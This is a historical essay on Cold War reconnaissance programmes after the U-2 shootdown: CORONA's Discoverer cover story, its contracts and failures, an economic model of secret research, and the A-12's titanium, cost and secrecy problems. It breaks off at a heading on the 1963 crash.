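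The exhibition of the wreckage in Moscow made denial very difficult. Time's *Tracked Toward Trouble* reported that the long wings were remarkably intact and that American makers' labels were legible on the cameras and electronic equipment. It also identified the engine as a J57. Pedlow and Welzenbach write that this aircraft had the newer and more powerful J75, so the magazine seems to have missed the plane's main improvement even with the wreck on display. Soviet investigators learned far more because, according to Orlov, they recovered large rolls of exposed film and developed much of it almost without loss. The film showed them both the targets and the quality of the photographs.

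Allen Dulles offered to take the blame and resign, but Eisenhower refused because he did not want the world to think he was not in control of his administration. On 11 May he defended the flights as a protection against surprise attack, which was nearly the same statement Killian and Land had proposed in June 1956. Making that statement on 5 May might not have saved the Paris meeting, since Khrushchev would still have had a captured pilot and a grievance, but it would have kept the government from being caught in a series of lies. It would also have helped NASA, which had lent its name to the weather story and withdrew its support that summer to protect its reputation.

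The CIA still had to hide Britain's sponsorship of the program, so Bissell's office flew the British pilots out of Turkey as soon as it learned that Powers was alive.

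## CORONA: hiding a satellite launched in public, 1958 to 1972

When a Soviet missile brought down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 in May 1960, the CIA and the Air Force had been trying for almost a year to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. They could not hide the launches, and American newspapers had already discussed the Air Force's plans for a spy satellite. The sponsors of CORONA therefore let the public see the satellite and lied about its purpose.

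### The staged cancellation

The Air Force plan, WS-117L, grew out of satellite studies that RAND had begun in 1946. Lockheed won the design competition in 1956, and the work went to its missile division, which was separate from Kelly Johnson's Skunk Works. The main version was to send its pictures to the ground by radio, which proved too difficult for many years. A simpler interim version would use the Thor missile as its first stage and drop exposed film back to earth in a capsule.

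Before 1958 the project was short of money. According to Joseph and Poznansky's *Secret Innovation* (2024), Donald Quarles, then Secretary of the Air Force, refused to let anyone build even a mock-up without his approval. He distrusted unproven technology, and Eisenhower's administration wanted to cut non-essential defence spending and present its space effort as peaceful. Colonel Frederic Oder, who ran WS-117L, responded with a plan nicknamed Second Story, in which the Air Force would appear to drop the satellite while the CIA secretly continued it.

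Sputnik made senior officials more receptive. On 24 October 1957 the President's Board of Consultants on Foreign Intelligence Activities warned Eisenhower that neither WS-117L nor a successor to the U-2 was likely to be ready before the spring of 1959, when the U-2 would probably be obsolete over the Soviet Union. James Killian, by then Eisenhower's science adviser, discussed the gap with Edwin Land and others. They favoured repeating the U-2 arrangement, with Richard Bissell in charge alongside his former deputy Osmund Ritland, now a general in the Air Force's missile division.

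On 28 February 1958 Roy Johnson, director of the Defense Department's new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), ordered the Air Force to cancel the interim satellite. The same memorandum let the Air Force use Thor rockets to test Lockheed's satellite vehicle and to recover "biological specimens" to prepare for manned flight. According to the CIA's *CORONA Program History Volume II Governmental Activities* (1976), this order became the basis of CORONA's first cover story. The order ended only the Thor version of WS-117L, and the Air Force openly continued the rest, though Joseph and Poznansky write as if Oder's plan was to cancel the whole program.

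The cancellation was aimed first at the Air Force officers and Lockheed engineers who had worked on the interim satellite and would have been curious if it had vanished without explanation. Security officers then cleared a limited number of people in each company and told them the work would go on.

The planners had meant to hide CORONA inside the first phase of WS-117L, but by September 1958 so many people knew WS-117L as a reconnaissance programme that everything connected with it looked suspicious. Foreign opinion had also turned against overflights, and the planners feared that senior officials might cancel CORONA if it was still associated with spying. ARPA therefore split WS-117L in two. The satellites due to fly on the larger Atlas rocket became SENTRY, later renamed SAMOS. The Thor launches, which would carry CORONA, were presented as a research series, soon named Discoverer.

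### Two sets of contracts

From 24 to 26 March 1958 Bissell and Ritland met Lockheed's representatives, led by James Plummer, at the Flamingo Motel in San Mateo, California. They confirmed that a capsule would bring the film back and chose General Electric to make it.

They changed the camera soon afterwards. The Air Force's interim design had a lens with a six-inch focal length, in a pod that spun to stay steady, and would have resolved objects about 60 feet across. Itek, a company only three months old, offered a 24-inch lens on a satellite that stayed level with the horizon, and promised a resolution of 20 feet. Bissell acknowledged in his project outline that the older design could have flown up to six months earlier with less technical risk. He considered building both, but decided that a second camera would cost too much and make the cover harder to maintain.

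Bissell sent the outline to the White House on 16 April 1958, and Andrew Goodpaster telephoned later that day to say that Eisenhower had approved it. On 29 April Lockheed accepted a letter contract that the CIA's contracting officer had signed under a false name. The contract was backdated to 15 March, the day the Air Force's contract stopped, so Lockheed had no gap in its funding.

The government bought the satellite in two ways. It ordered the rockets openly and the reconnaissance equipment secretly.

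| Part | Maker | How the government bought it |
|---|---|---|
| Thor first stage | Douglas Aircraft | openly, with ARPA money |
| Agena second stage, which stayed in orbit and held the camera steady | Lockheed, at Sunnyvale | openly, with ARPA money |
| Camera | Itek, with Fairchild Camera and Instrument building it | secretly, through Lockheed |
| Film capsule | General Electric | secretly, through Lockheed |
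| Assembly of the payload | Lockheed, at a hidden plant | secretly, from the CIA |
| Film processing | Eastman Kodak | secretly, at first under its U-2 contracts |

Lockheed was told to keep as much as possible in the open. The government charged an item to the cover programme if it could order the item without revealing its use. Bissell's staff disguised CORONA's spending even within the CIA, entering it under the U-2's accounts so that the comptroller's office would not ask about a new project.

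Cleared Air Force auditors checked the contractors' books, as they had for the U-2, and completed the final audit of General Electric's first contract in July 1963. The CIA blacked out almost all the dollar figures in the released copy of its history, so the total cost does not appear there, but the history does describe disputes over money. Bissell's first estimate left out the Thor rockets, four engineering flights and three flights with animals, and in August 1958 he had to explain the resulting increase to the Director of the Budget. The Budget Bureau also questioned the cost of the animal flights, which were partly for cover. In November ARPA cancelled four of the twelve CORONA flights and two of the three animal flights.

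Allen Dulles asked for a meeting to discuss the cuts, and by the spring of 1959 the White House had approved a longer programme of twenty CORONA flights. Bissell had controlled almost all the cash for the U-2, but most of the money for CORONA came from the Defense Department. Bissell wrote for the record that he would "never again assume any responsibility for the success of a major program" without reasonable control of its funds.

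The contract with Lockheed also gave technical direction to "several agencies" jointly, with an Air Force officer handling daily questions. Bissell and Ritland made this work because they trusted each other. After both had left, the CIA and the Air Force fought over who was in charge. In August 1964 the director of the National Reconnaissance Office, the secret agency set up in 1961 to coordinate all such projects, told the contractors without the CIA's agreement that another company would take over systems engineering from Lockheed. Lockheed knew about the quarrel and declined to sign a new contract, but kept doing the work until the agencies settled it.

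### Itek's backers

Lockheed was large enough to absorb a delayed payment, but Itek was a start-up. Richard Leghorn, the early advocate of high-altitude reconnaissance, founded the company, and Laurance Rockefeller was an early investor. In January 1958 Itek took over the staff of a Boston University laboratory that had designed cameras for the Air Force.

CORONA made this small company the designer of a spy satellite's most important part, its camera, and Itek needed more private money to take on the work. Leghorn could tell almost none of its backers why. Only the CIA could grant a clearance for CORONA, and only to people with a direct part in the project, which ruled out most investors. An investor who knew about Itek's Air Force work could have learned only that the Air Force had cancelled the interim satellite, which made the company's prospects look worse than they were.

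The backers therefore had to rely on the reputation of the people running the company. This gave them little protection, because Itek had to hide its order book and its progress on its main product, which investors would normally check in a young company. The risk was real, since Itek delivered cameras late and overspent on its first contract, and its first improved camera was not ready for testing until June 1960.

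The government also reduced the risk by letting Itek keep more than 1,000 pieces of government equipment from a cancelled Air Force photographic project, so the company did not have to buy its own. Because Itek was so new, an Air Force auditor examined how it planned to look after the equipment and found its procedures generally adequate.

### The plant on the helicopter site

Lockheed built the Agena at Sunnyvale, in plain view of thousands of employees. It assembled the CORONA payload a few miles away, in a building on the site of the Hiller helicopter company. According to the CIA's *CORONA Program History Volume V System Integration* (1976), this plant grew from about 3,100 square feet of leased offices in 1958 to nearly 78,000 square feet by 1965.

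At first Bissell personally approved every clearance. By 1959 his office in Washington held staff meetings in two sessions, with separate minutes for people who knew about CORONA and people who did not. But at the plant, cleared people from different companies worked side by side. Lockheed managed the plant, while Itek, Fairchild and General Electric kept crews there and government representatives had permanent desks. Mechanics and bench assemblers suggested changes as often as designers did. One team could receive the parts of a payload, test them, take the assembled payload to the launch base, help to control it in orbit and remove the film after recovery.

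Like the Skunk Works, the plant was strict about who could enter and relaxed about what people inside could discuss. Lockheed had no formal quality programme there until 1961, and its early test procedures were mostly handwritten. This may have contributed to the early failures, but it does not explain the setbacks of 1963. That year, two failures of the Thor and seven of the Agena, both rocket stages the government had bought openly, spoiled more than half of sixteen launches, including those of two related satellites.

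Bissell had planned to launch under cover of the animal flights, replacing an animal capsule with the camera just before firing so that only a few people would know. That proved impossible, because engineers had to connect the camera payload to the Agena for electrical tests in a building where uncleared people also worked. They covered the payload with a small hut known as the doghouse and fitted a fan to cool it. They bent one fan blade so that it ticked against the guard and masked the noise of the camera, and maintenance men at the base never understood why nobody wanted the fan repaired.

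The base also required an escort with red lights for any truck carrying explosives, and the payload contained small rockets. Lockheed obtained a permit from the California Highway Patrol and put removable warning signs on the truck. Near the base, the driver turned onto a side road, removed the signs, and then entered as if delivering ordinary freight. The base's safety staff presumably did not know what was inside, so the disguise kept the payload secret at some risk to other people.

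### Animals and a polar orbit

The government announced Discoverer in December 1958. It said the flights would first test rockets and guidance, then carry living specimens to help the man-in-space programme, and that some results would be secret for national security. The planners thought complete silence would only make reporters and Soviet intelligence more curious.

Their cover plan had different stories for different audiences. The public would hear about biology and engineering. Launch crews, factory workers and officers who could guess more would get fuller, partly classified explanations, such as payloads for space navigation and for warning of missile attack. ARPA meant to develop those two payloads to support the story. The plan also included a secret explanation for the camera, to be used only if a malfunction exposed it.

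The planners also had to explain the orbit. A satellite that photographs the Soviet Union needs to pass near the poles, because its path then crosses every latitude as the earth turns beneath it. The official reason for this orbit was range safety. A rocket fired east from the Californian base would have flown over populated land, and one fired west would have lost the extra speed from the earth's rotation, so the base launched south. The safety argument was true, which made it a good cover. The planners wanted the passes over the Soviet Union to seem "coincidental rather than intentional". The satellite also flew low, which gave sharper pictures, and they planned to say that the United States could not lift so heavy a satellite any higher.

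The plan scheduled mice for two early launches and a monkey or other primate for a third. After the budget cuts, only one animal flight remained in the March 1959 plan, and Bissell described it as largely for cover. He warned in that plan that the technical press and communist governments would suspect reconnaissance, however good the explanations were. He asked for an immediate decision on whether the government wanted to deny the true purpose of the 1960 flights as well.

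### Failures in public

The first launch attempt, around the turn of 1959, failed on the pad when a faulty timer fired small rockets on the Agena before the Thor had lifted off. The CIA history calls the result a "six inch apogee", or highest point. On 28 February 1959 the Air Force announced the launch of the first Discoverer. The first camera flew on 25 June, close to the date in Bissell's outline.

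That camera model flew ten times. Four of the satellites never reached orbit, four failed in orbit, and one released a capsule that nobody recovered. One cause was the film's acetate base, which turned brittle in a vacuum and broke up as it ran over the rollers. A camera that passed its tests on the ground could still fail in space. Itek and Lockheed told the government that only the film's maker could solve the problem. Eastman Kodak produced film on a tougher polyester base, and the camera worked with it in orbit on 15 April 1960.

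The capsule on that flight was lost because the small rockets meant to keep it pointing the right way by spinning it failed. The programme stopped launching while Lockheed designed a system that used jets of cold gas instead, which it and General Electric tested around the clock.

Engineers often had to improvise. Helms, by then the CIA's director, told an audience in 1972 that the engineers had once made a cover for the payload from ping-pong balls, brown paper and piano wire. They tested it on a sports car on the Bayshore freeway, and the highway patrol gave the test engineer a speeding ticket.

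The launches were public, but their failures helped the cover story. Perry (1973) points out in *A History of Satellite Reconnaissance* that it was fairly easy to pretend Discoverer was a research satellite while most of its missions failed. Reporters correctly saw the Air Force having trouble with an experimental rocket, and there were no results for outsiders to ask to see. The public didn't know how much each failure mattered to American intelligence, which had no new photographs of the Soviet interior after the U-2 stopped flying there.

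On 11 August 1960 a crew recovered Discoverer XIII's capsule from the Pacific. It was the first object brought back from orbit, and the government could display it publicly because it carried test instruments instead of film. On 19 August an aircraft caught Discoverer XIV's capsule in the air as it descended by parachute. The capsule held 20 pounds of film. CORONA had taken 28 months from Eisenhower's approval to return film, about nine months longer than the U-2 had taken to reach the Soviet Union.

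### What the film showed

Discoverer XIV flew for one day and passed over the Soviet Union about eight times. Arthur Lundahl, who ran the CIA's photographic interpretation centre, said it photographed 1.5 million square miles of the country and that his staff produced 130 pages of analysis in less than a week. According to Helms, this single flight covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights since 1956.

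The U-2, built to pick out objects less than ten feet across, took much sharper pictures than the early CORONA cameras, which Lockheed expected to resolve about 25 feet. CORONA was therefore better suited to finding things, such as an unknown missile site under construction, than to examining them. A satellite could search a large area without risking a pilot, but it could not wait for the clouds to clear. Bissell estimated that CORONA would have to cover the Soviet Union twice a year to get even moderately complete photographs of the more important areas.

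The capsules also became much more reliable, as the CIA's figures for the main camera systems show:

| Camera system | Dates of launches | Satellites launched | Capsules recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | June 1959 to September 1960 | 10 | 1 of 10 |
| C Prime | October 1960 to November 1961 | 10 | 5 of 10 |
| C Triple Prime | August 1961 to January 1962 | 6 | 4 of 6 |
| MURAL, with two cameras for stereo pictures | February 1962 to December 1963 | 26 | 20 of 26 |
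| J-1, with two capsules | August 1963 to September 1969 | 52 | 94 of 104 |
| J-3, with two capsules and improved cameras | September 1967 to May 1972 | 17 | 32 of 34 |

Recovering a capsule did not guarantee useful photographs. Perry counts only three successful C Prime missions, although the CIA lists five recovered C Prime capsules. The CIA's totals are 145 launches and 165 recoveries. The recoveries include capsules from ARGON, an Army mapping camera that the CIA placed under CORONA's security rules, and LANYARD, a sharper camera that flew three times.

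By the end of the 1960s, CORONA's best cameras had a resolution of five to six feet. Helms said that by 1965 CORONA had photographed every Soviet intercontinental missile base, and that in 1968 the CIA could state flatly that the Soviet Union had built no new ones in the past year. Ruling out new bases required searching almost everywhere, which the U-2's few flights had never allowed.

### From a false story to silence

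Discoverer's cover story became harder to maintain as the program succeeded. In 1958 the planners had advised officials to describe the flights as hardware tests, not as a way of gathering scientific data, to avoid interference from "the vast number of scientists who claim a right to such data". But the government had also vaguely suggested that Discoverer might carry scientific experiments. Perry writes that once capsules came back regularly, too many scientists wanted to know when they could fly their bulky instruments, or at least when they would receive the biological and astrophysical results.

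CORONA's cover story presented it as a research programme, so scientists asked to fly experiments on it. The planners had expected this problem but had no good solution. Refusing every scientist would have made people wonder what the capsules contained, and carrying real experiments would have taken up weight and space that the cameras needed.

The shooting down of the U-2 had also made lying riskier. Perry mentions that in 1961 managers gave the stereo version of CORONA a separate code name, partly out of concern that linking CORONA to the supposedly scientific Discoverer would damage American credibility. Exposure of the Discoverer cover story, which involved animals and the man-in-space programme, would have embarrassed the government again.

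President Kennedy's administration chose to say less about all military satellites. It reduced publicity about SAMOS in 1961, and Discoverer 37, the last satellite with that name, went up on 13 January 1962. After that the government announced CORONA flights only as Defense Department satellite launches, the same description it used for every other military satellite. A Defense Department directive of 1962 made this secrecy a general rule. Perry dates the decline of the cover story to late 1962, but this must be a mistake, because he also says the January launch was the last to use the Discoverer name.

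In 1958 the planners had rejected silence because it would draw attention to Discoverer. The new policy applied silence to all military launches, so no single one stood out. It also removed the need to invent experiments and keep scientists satisfied. NASA, the American space agency, helped by launching genuine scientific satellites, which began to give researchers data of their own. The policy gave foreign governments reason to assume that some of the unexplained satellites were taking photographs. But this suspicion applied to the whole military space programme, and the government kept CORONA's name, cameras and pictures secret until 1995.

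### Capsules in the wrong place

A capsule that came down in the wrong place could expose the reconnaissance mission that the launch announcements hid. To keep other countries from recovering one at sea, engineers fitted a valve that dissolved in salt water and sank the capsule after 48 to 90 hours, which left time for a late rescue. One MURAL capsule landed about 1,000 miles from its target, and searchers lost its radio signal overnight. The next morning they spotted the capsule by the glint of sunlight on its gold coating and saved all 78 pounds of film.

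The valve was no use if a capsule came down on land. In April 1959 Discoverer II released its capsule at the wrong moment, and the capsule apparently landed on or near Spitsbergen, a Norwegian island in the Arctic where the Soviet Union ran coal mines. Searchers found nothing, and some Americans suspected that Soviet miners had taken it, though nobody has proved this. The loss probably did little harm, because the first CORONA camera did not fly until June. Anyone who opened the capsule would have found equipment that fitted the official story, although its heat shield and parachute could have shown Soviet engineers how the United States planned to recover capsules from orbit.

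A CORONA satellite launched in April 1964 failed in orbit, and one of its capsules came down near the town of La Fría, Venezuela, where farm workers found it that July. Local people took pieces of it, and a photographer reported it to the American embassy in Caracas. American officials collected the remains and treated the matter as a failed space experiment. Earlier capsules had been marked "secret", which showed finders that they were valuable. Later ones offered a reward in eight languages for their return.

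Soviet leaders had reason to expect that the United States would photograph them from space, since the American press had discussed WS-117L for years. At the Paris meeting of May 1960, Khrushchev said that he objected to aircraft and that other countries were free to photograph Soviet territory from satellites. CORONA did not return any film until three months later, so the remark shows that he expected spy satellites, but not that he knew Discoverer was a cover for one.

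In June 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a United Nations declaration against using satellites to gather intelligence over foreign territory. Its own first successful spy satellite had flown that spring, and it dropped the demand in 1963. In April 1962 the American Deputy Secretary of Defense had written a memorandum on how American actions at the United Nations might affect satellite reconnaissance, and in May Killian had asked Kennedy to decide how much to keep secret.

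The clearest Soviet statement is in the arms agreements that Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 26 May 1972, the day after the last CORONA launch. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification. In October, Lundahl told a closed audience that the phrase meant CORONA and its successors. By May the Soviet government accepted that satellites photographed its missile bases. None of these statements shows that it knew CORONA's name, the CIA's part in the programme or the quality of the pictures.

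### Did secrecy let researchers test a risky idea?

Joseph and Poznansky use CORONA to argue that when researchers hide early work even from their managers, an organisation can produce inventions that a more open one would reject. In their model, a researcher and a manager may want exactly the same thing, but neither knows whether an idea will be useful or harmful. A pilot test would give them a better estimate, but both the test and the later decision to use the invention bring political damage, such as blame for waste. Whoever makes a decision takes the full damage, and the other person takes less.

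Suppose a pilot test costs the person who authorises it 2 units and the other person 1. Putting the invention into use costs them 6 and 3 respectively. The test has a 40 per cent chance of a good result, in which case the invention is worth 10 to each of them. If the result is bad, they drop the idea.

In an open organisation the manager has to authorise both steps. His expected gain is 0.4 × (10 − 6) − 2, or −0.4, so he refuses. A researcher who runs the test secretly pays the full 2 for it. If it succeeds, the manager authorises the invention, because it is now worth more than it costs him, and he takes on most of the later cost. Her expected gain is 0.4 × (10 − 3) − 2, or 0.8, so she goes ahead.

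The manager may therefore prefer not to look. If he discovers the test, he has to either approve it at full cost or stop it and gain nothing. If he stays ignorant, his expected gain is 0.4 × (10 − 6) − 1, or 0.6. Joseph and Poznansky call this a "don't-ask-don't-tell" arrangement. It depends on the researcher reporting results honestly, which they think is likely only if she cares about the consequences of using a bad invention.

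They expect secrecy to matter most for two kinds of idea. The first promises a great deal but needs objectionable research, as in MKULTRA, the CIA's mind-control experiments, in which staff gave people drugs without their knowledge. The second is so new that nobody can tell whether it will succeed or fail badly. The average forecast for such an idea may be close to zero, but testing it is very informative. They put CORONA in the second group because nobody had put a satellite into orbit before Sputnik.

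The first half of Joseph and Poznansky's CORONA case is persuasive. The Air Force project was open to its managers and to Congress, and Quarles's refusal did lead Oder to look for a way round him. The second half is weaker. They set aside the period after Sputnik because the Soviet success changed what policymakers thought possible and urgent, but the CIA received CORONA in that period. Their case therefore includes the refusal but not a secret test that changed a manager's mind.

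The CIA's records do not show such a test either. Eisenhower and Killian were involved before the secret project began. Quarles, by then Deputy Secretary of Defense, was among the officials who received the plan favourably. Bissell sent the White House a written outline with a schedule and a budget before Lockheed signed its contract. Budget officials later questioned the costs, and ARPA cut the number of flights. The people who might have said no knew what they were approving, and approved it before anyone had tested a camera in space. Joseph and Poznansky point to oral briefings and a reported approval on the back of an envelope as signs that leaders wanted to be able to deny knowledge. That may be so, but the written outline made denial harder.

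Secrecy did protect CORONA from people outside the President's circle. Most members of Congress, foreign governments and the scientists who asked about Discoverer did not know that a spy satellite was failing repeatedly. The cover planners feared that officials would cancel a programme known to be for reconnaissance. Joseph and Poznansky allow for several layers of management, so one could treat the President's circle as the researchers and Congress as the manager. But Congress never received the results, so it had no choice to make.

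SAMOS is the best evidence that secrecy was not the main reason for CORONA's success. It came from the same Air Force programme, the press described it as a spy satellite, and it continued to receive money after Sputnik despite long technical difficulties. An openly acknowledged project could therefore survive once the Soviet Union had shown that satellites worked. CORONA succeeded first largely because it returned film in a capsule instead of sending pictures by radio. The Air Force had already chosen film return in its interim plan before the CIA took over.

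## The A-12 and the limits of a larger secret, 1957 to 1968

The CIA started looking for a faster spy plane before it had a satellite. In August 1956, a month after the first U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, Bissell doubted that the plane could survive there for another six months. He and his Air Force assistant, Colonel Jack Gibbs, spent the late summer asking aircraft companies for ideas. Northrop suggested a gigantic, slow aircraft that would cruise at up to 90,000 feet, but Soviet radar would still have detected it.

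In 1957 the institute near Boston that was trying to hide the U-2 from radar in Project RAINBOW found a better approach. Its staff worked out that supersonic speed greatly reduced the chance of radar detection. Radars of that time swept round the sky, and each pulse that struck an aircraft made a spot of light appear on the operator's screen and then fade. The weaker the echo, the fainter the spot and the sooner it vanished. Frank Rodgers, the institute's chief radar engineer, calculated that an aircraft flying two or three times as fast as usual, near 90,000 feet, would leave such a brief spot that an operator could hardly follow it. The aircraft also needed a small radar cross section, which measures how large an object appears to radar. Rodgers's limit was ten square metres, and he preferred about five.

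The idea depended on a person watching the radar screen, but by 1962 the Soviet Union had a radar that did not rely on someone watching.

### Lockheed against Convair

Early in 1958 Bissell asked for designs from Lockheed and from Convair, a division of General Dynamics that was building the Air Force's supersonic B-58 bomber. Both companies worked through the spring and summer without a contract or government money. Land again chaired a panel to judge the designs. The Navy proposed a rubber aircraft that a balloon would lift and a rocket would then accelerate, but Kelly Johnson calculated that the balloon would have to be a mile across.

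On 17 December 1958 Bissell proposed to Eisenhower an order for 12 aircraft at about $100 million. The President supported the idea but questioned ordering any before one had been tested.

Convair's first serious design, the FISH, was a small craft that would drop from a faster version of the B-58 and fly at 4.2 times the speed of sound. The Air Force cancelled that version of the bomber in June 1959, which left nothing to launch the FISH. Lockheed's A-11 could take off from a runway, but Johnson had refused to compromise its aerodynamics to shrink its radar echo. Land's panel rejected both designs on 14 July. Eisenhower still gave final approval to the search six days later, because he was worried about the U-2 and knew that CORONA was in trouble.

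In August the companies submitted new designs, both with the Pratt & Whitney J58 engine and a planned speed of Mach 3.2. Lockheed's A-12 would fly slightly higher for most of its journey. Lockheed asked $96.6 million for 12 aircraft without engines, against $121.6 million for Convair's KINGFISH. Some of the CIA's representatives preferred KINGFISH because it was smaller and had its engines inside the body, which gave it a weaker radar echo.

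The Air Force members of the selection panel persuaded the others to choose Lockheed over Convair. Convair had run late and over budget on the B-58, whereas Lockheed had built the U-2 on time and for less than the agreed price. The CIA had also already cleared the key employees of Lockheed's Skunk Works, while any rival would have had to set up a secure workshop before it could start. The first secret contract therefore made it easier for the same company to win the next. The panel chose the A-12 on 29 August 1959. *Archangel*, a CIA history of the aircraft (Robarge 2012), quotes Johnson's log of a meeting the day before, at which Bissell agreed that Lockheed's method of doing business "will be identical to that of the U-2".

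### The price of a smaller echo

As a condition, the panel gave Lockheed until 1 January 1960 to prove that it could reduce the A-12's radar echo. The CIA paid the company $4.5 million for four months of work. The project got a new code name, OXCART, from a random list.

Lockheed built a full-size model and put it on a pylon in front of radars run by the engineering firm EG&G. EG&G moved the tests to Groom Lake because the pylon at its existing range was too weak and drivers could see it from a nearby highway. The model was in place at Groom Lake by 18 November 1959. Rodgers and Edward Purcell, who sat on Land's panel, thought that a continuously curving surface would have few corners to reflect a pulse back to the radar. Johnson therefore added thin, curved extensions called chines along the body, which gave the A-12 its cobra-like look and, to his relief, some extra lift. He also leaned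 the two tail fins inward by 15 degrees and made them almost entirely of non-metallic material. Purcell suggested adding caesium to the fuel to weaken the radar echo from the exhaust.

These changes reduced the altitude the aircraft could reach, and Bissell was very upset because he had promised Eisenhower a certain height. Johnson regained the lost altitude by taking 1,000 pounds off the aircraft and adding 2,000 pounds of fuel. He wrote in his log that there were "no performance margins left" and that the project was now 12 times as hard as anything Lockheed had done, instead of ten, which matched the aircraft's number.

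On 26 January 1960 Bissell told Kelly Johnson of Lockheed to build 12 aircraft, and the CIA and Lockheed signed the contract on 11 February. Like the U-2 contract, it had a clause that let the two sides review the cost, but this time the CIA had to use it several times.

### Titanium

At Mach 3.2, friction with the air would heat most of the A-12's skin to between 500 and 600 degrees Fahrenheit, and parts near the engines to over 1,000. Aluminium would fail at those temperatures and steel was too heavy, so Johnson chose a titanium alloy, almost as strong as stainless steel at about half the weight, for more than 90 per cent of the airframe.

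Lockheed ordered the alloy from the Titanium Metals Corporation, an American supplier whose officials evidently did not know what it was for. A large aircraft maker could buy titanium without explaining why, so the order needed less disguise than the order for the U-2's altimeters had. But the supplier was still learning to control the quality of the metal and had no particular reason to give a difficult customer priority. Lockheed had to reject up to 80 per cent of the early deliveries, though Robarge puts the figure at 95 per cent.

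In 1961 a delegation from CIA headquarters visited the company and told its officials about the project's aims and high priority. *The Oxcart Story*, McIninch's article in the CIA's classified journal, says the supply became consistently satisfactory only after that visit. The company might have improved anyway as it gained experience, but McIninch was close to the events. The name is a pseudonym for John Parangosky, the CIA's manager for OXCART, according to Chris Pocock's notes for the National Security Archive (2013). If the visit did cause the improvement, hiding the purpose from the supplier had delayed the project by months, and telling a few executives fixed the problem.

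A more famous story is that the CIA bought some of the titanium from the Soviet Union through intermediary firms. Robarge repeats it, writing that the metal was scarce and that the CIA got some covertly from the country with the largest known reserves. He cites only a page of the memoir by Ben Rich, who worked on the A-12's engine inlets and later ran the Skunk Works. The accounts by Pedlow and Welzenbach and by McIninch, written for readers with clearances, both discuss the titanium supply, but neither mentions a Soviet purchase.

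The story is possible, because a trading company could have bought the base metal without revealing anything about an aircraft, and an American mill would still have had to turn it into alloy. But Rich did not work in purchasing and may have heard the story second-hand, and none of these accounts gives a date, a quantity or the name of a firm. No contract or shipping record has turned up, so the story depends on Rich's memory.

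Lockheed's troubles continued after it received good titanium. The metal broke ordinary drills, and workers found that chlorine and cadmium weakened it. Wing panels welded in summer failed within weeks, while those welded in winter lasted, because the Burbank water supply had extra chlorine in summer to stop algae. Plating from cadmium-coated wrenches made bolt heads drop off, so Lockheed had to search hundreds of toolboxes for the wrenches. No outside shop could have taught the company any of this, and it did much of its own milling and forging.

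### Costs and dates

The J58 engine was in worse shape than the airframe. It came from a cancelled Navy project and had to reach a level of performance no jet engine had achieved. By mid-1961 Pratt & Whitney had overspent so badly that the whole project might have stopped. Bissell went to the Navy, which transferred $38 million left over at the end of its budget year on the argument that it might use the J58 in future aircraft, though it never did.

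Lockheed had promised the first A-12 for the end of May 1961. When Johnson reported another delay that March, Bissell replied that he trusted it was the last "short of a severe earthquake in Burbank". Further delays followed, and Bissell stationed an aeronautical engineer at the factory. Johnson fitted an older engine, the J75, so that he could begin testing. Louis Schalk flew the aircraft for about 40 minutes on 26 April 1962, after a short and alarming flight the day before. The first A-12 with two of the intended J58 engines flew nine months later.

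By October 1961 Lockheed's costs had reached $136 million. To contain them, the CIA cut the order from 12 aircraft to 10. The new total was $161.2 million, which raised the price of each aircraft from about $8 million to $16 million. The cut did not last, and Robarge's inventory lists 13 A-12s, including one trainer, and two more aircraft that Lockheed adapted to carry drones.

| | U-2 | A-12 |
|---|---|---|
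| Aircraft in the first contract | 20 | 12 |
| Planned cost, without engines | $22.5 million | $96.6 million |
| Final cost per aircraft | $949,000 | more than $20 million |
| Planned first flight | 2 August 1955 | May 1961 |
| Actual first flight | 4 August 1955 | 26 April 1962 |
| Days from Eisenhower's approval to first flight | 253 | 1,011 |
| Lockheed's production workforce at its peak | 600 | nearly 8,000, including Air Force versions |

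Johnson's rules could not speed up the search for a fuel-tank sealant that survived the heat. Lockheed never found one, and the A-12 leaked fuel on the ground throughout its career.

### More people to tell

At Groom Lake the A-12 needed an 8,500-foot concrete runway, three more hangars, over 100 houses and half a million gallons of special fuel a month. Contractors worked double shifts from September 1960 until mid-1964, and resurfaced 18 miles of public highway so fuel trucks could reach the base. By the end of testing, the base had more than 1,800 residents, and three flights a day brought in workers from Burbank and Las Vegas.

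The CIA's cover story for the construction was that an engineering firm was doing radar studies and needed to be far from electronic interference. This was close to the truth, since EG&G was measuring radar echoes there. Nevada law required companies to report to the state the names of contract workers who stayed longer than 48 hours, and such a list would have revealed which firms were involved. The CIA's general counsel found that government employees were exempt, so the project appointed every contractor's employee who went to the site as a government consultant.

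The A-12 was too big for a cargo plane and too secret to fly from Burbank, so Lockheed sent the first one by road in February 1962. It travelled in a crate 35 feet wide and 105 feet long, escorted by highway patrol cars from two states. Crews had removed road signs, trimmed trees and levelled banks along the way. When a later delivery scraped a Greyhound bus that June, project managers immediately paid $4,890 for the damage to avoid having to explain the load's width in court. The crate hid the aircraft's shape, but it could hardly hide that Lockheed was moving something unusual.

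Flying was harder to disguise. A U-2 turned slowly and quietly above the airliners, but an A-12 at full speed had a turning radius of 86 miles, which took it far outside the closed airspace round the base, and people under its route complained about sonic booms. Because air traffic controllers would see the plane on radar, a CIA official briefed Najeeb Halaby, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, in early 1962. Halaby personally told his regional chiefs that controllers should report unusually fast, high aircraft in writing and not mention them over the radio. The Air Force gave similar instructions to the operators of the radar network that watched for Soviet bombers.

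These precautions meant that more people knew part of the secret. Halaby knew that the aircraft existed. His controllers knew at least that something was flying very fast over Nevada and that their superiors did not want to discuss it. Airline crews, whom nobody could brief in advance, saw it in flight.

Soviet satellites were a newer danger because they could in principle photograph the A-12's outline, which the crate and the radio silence hid from Americans. The first successful Soviet spy satellite flew in the same spring as the A-12. Lockheed had finished most of its work with the model on the pylon by then, but it could not keep a growing fleet indoors all the time. Thornton Barnes, a radar specialist who worked at Groom Lake, recalled decades later that staff received timetables of satellite passes and moved aircraft under cover before each one. The CIA histories don't describe this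 practice or what Soviet analysts saw.

Journalists knew something too. The editor of *Aviation Week*, the leading trade magazine, let officials know that he was aware of highly secret work at the Skunk Works and would not let another publication print the story first. By 1963 the project was staying out of print partly because he was willing to wait. Parangosky, writing as McIninch, says that "scarcely any accounts at all" had leaked before the government spoke. That fairly describes what appeared in print, but he was judging the secrecy of his own project.

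### The crash of 24 May 1963

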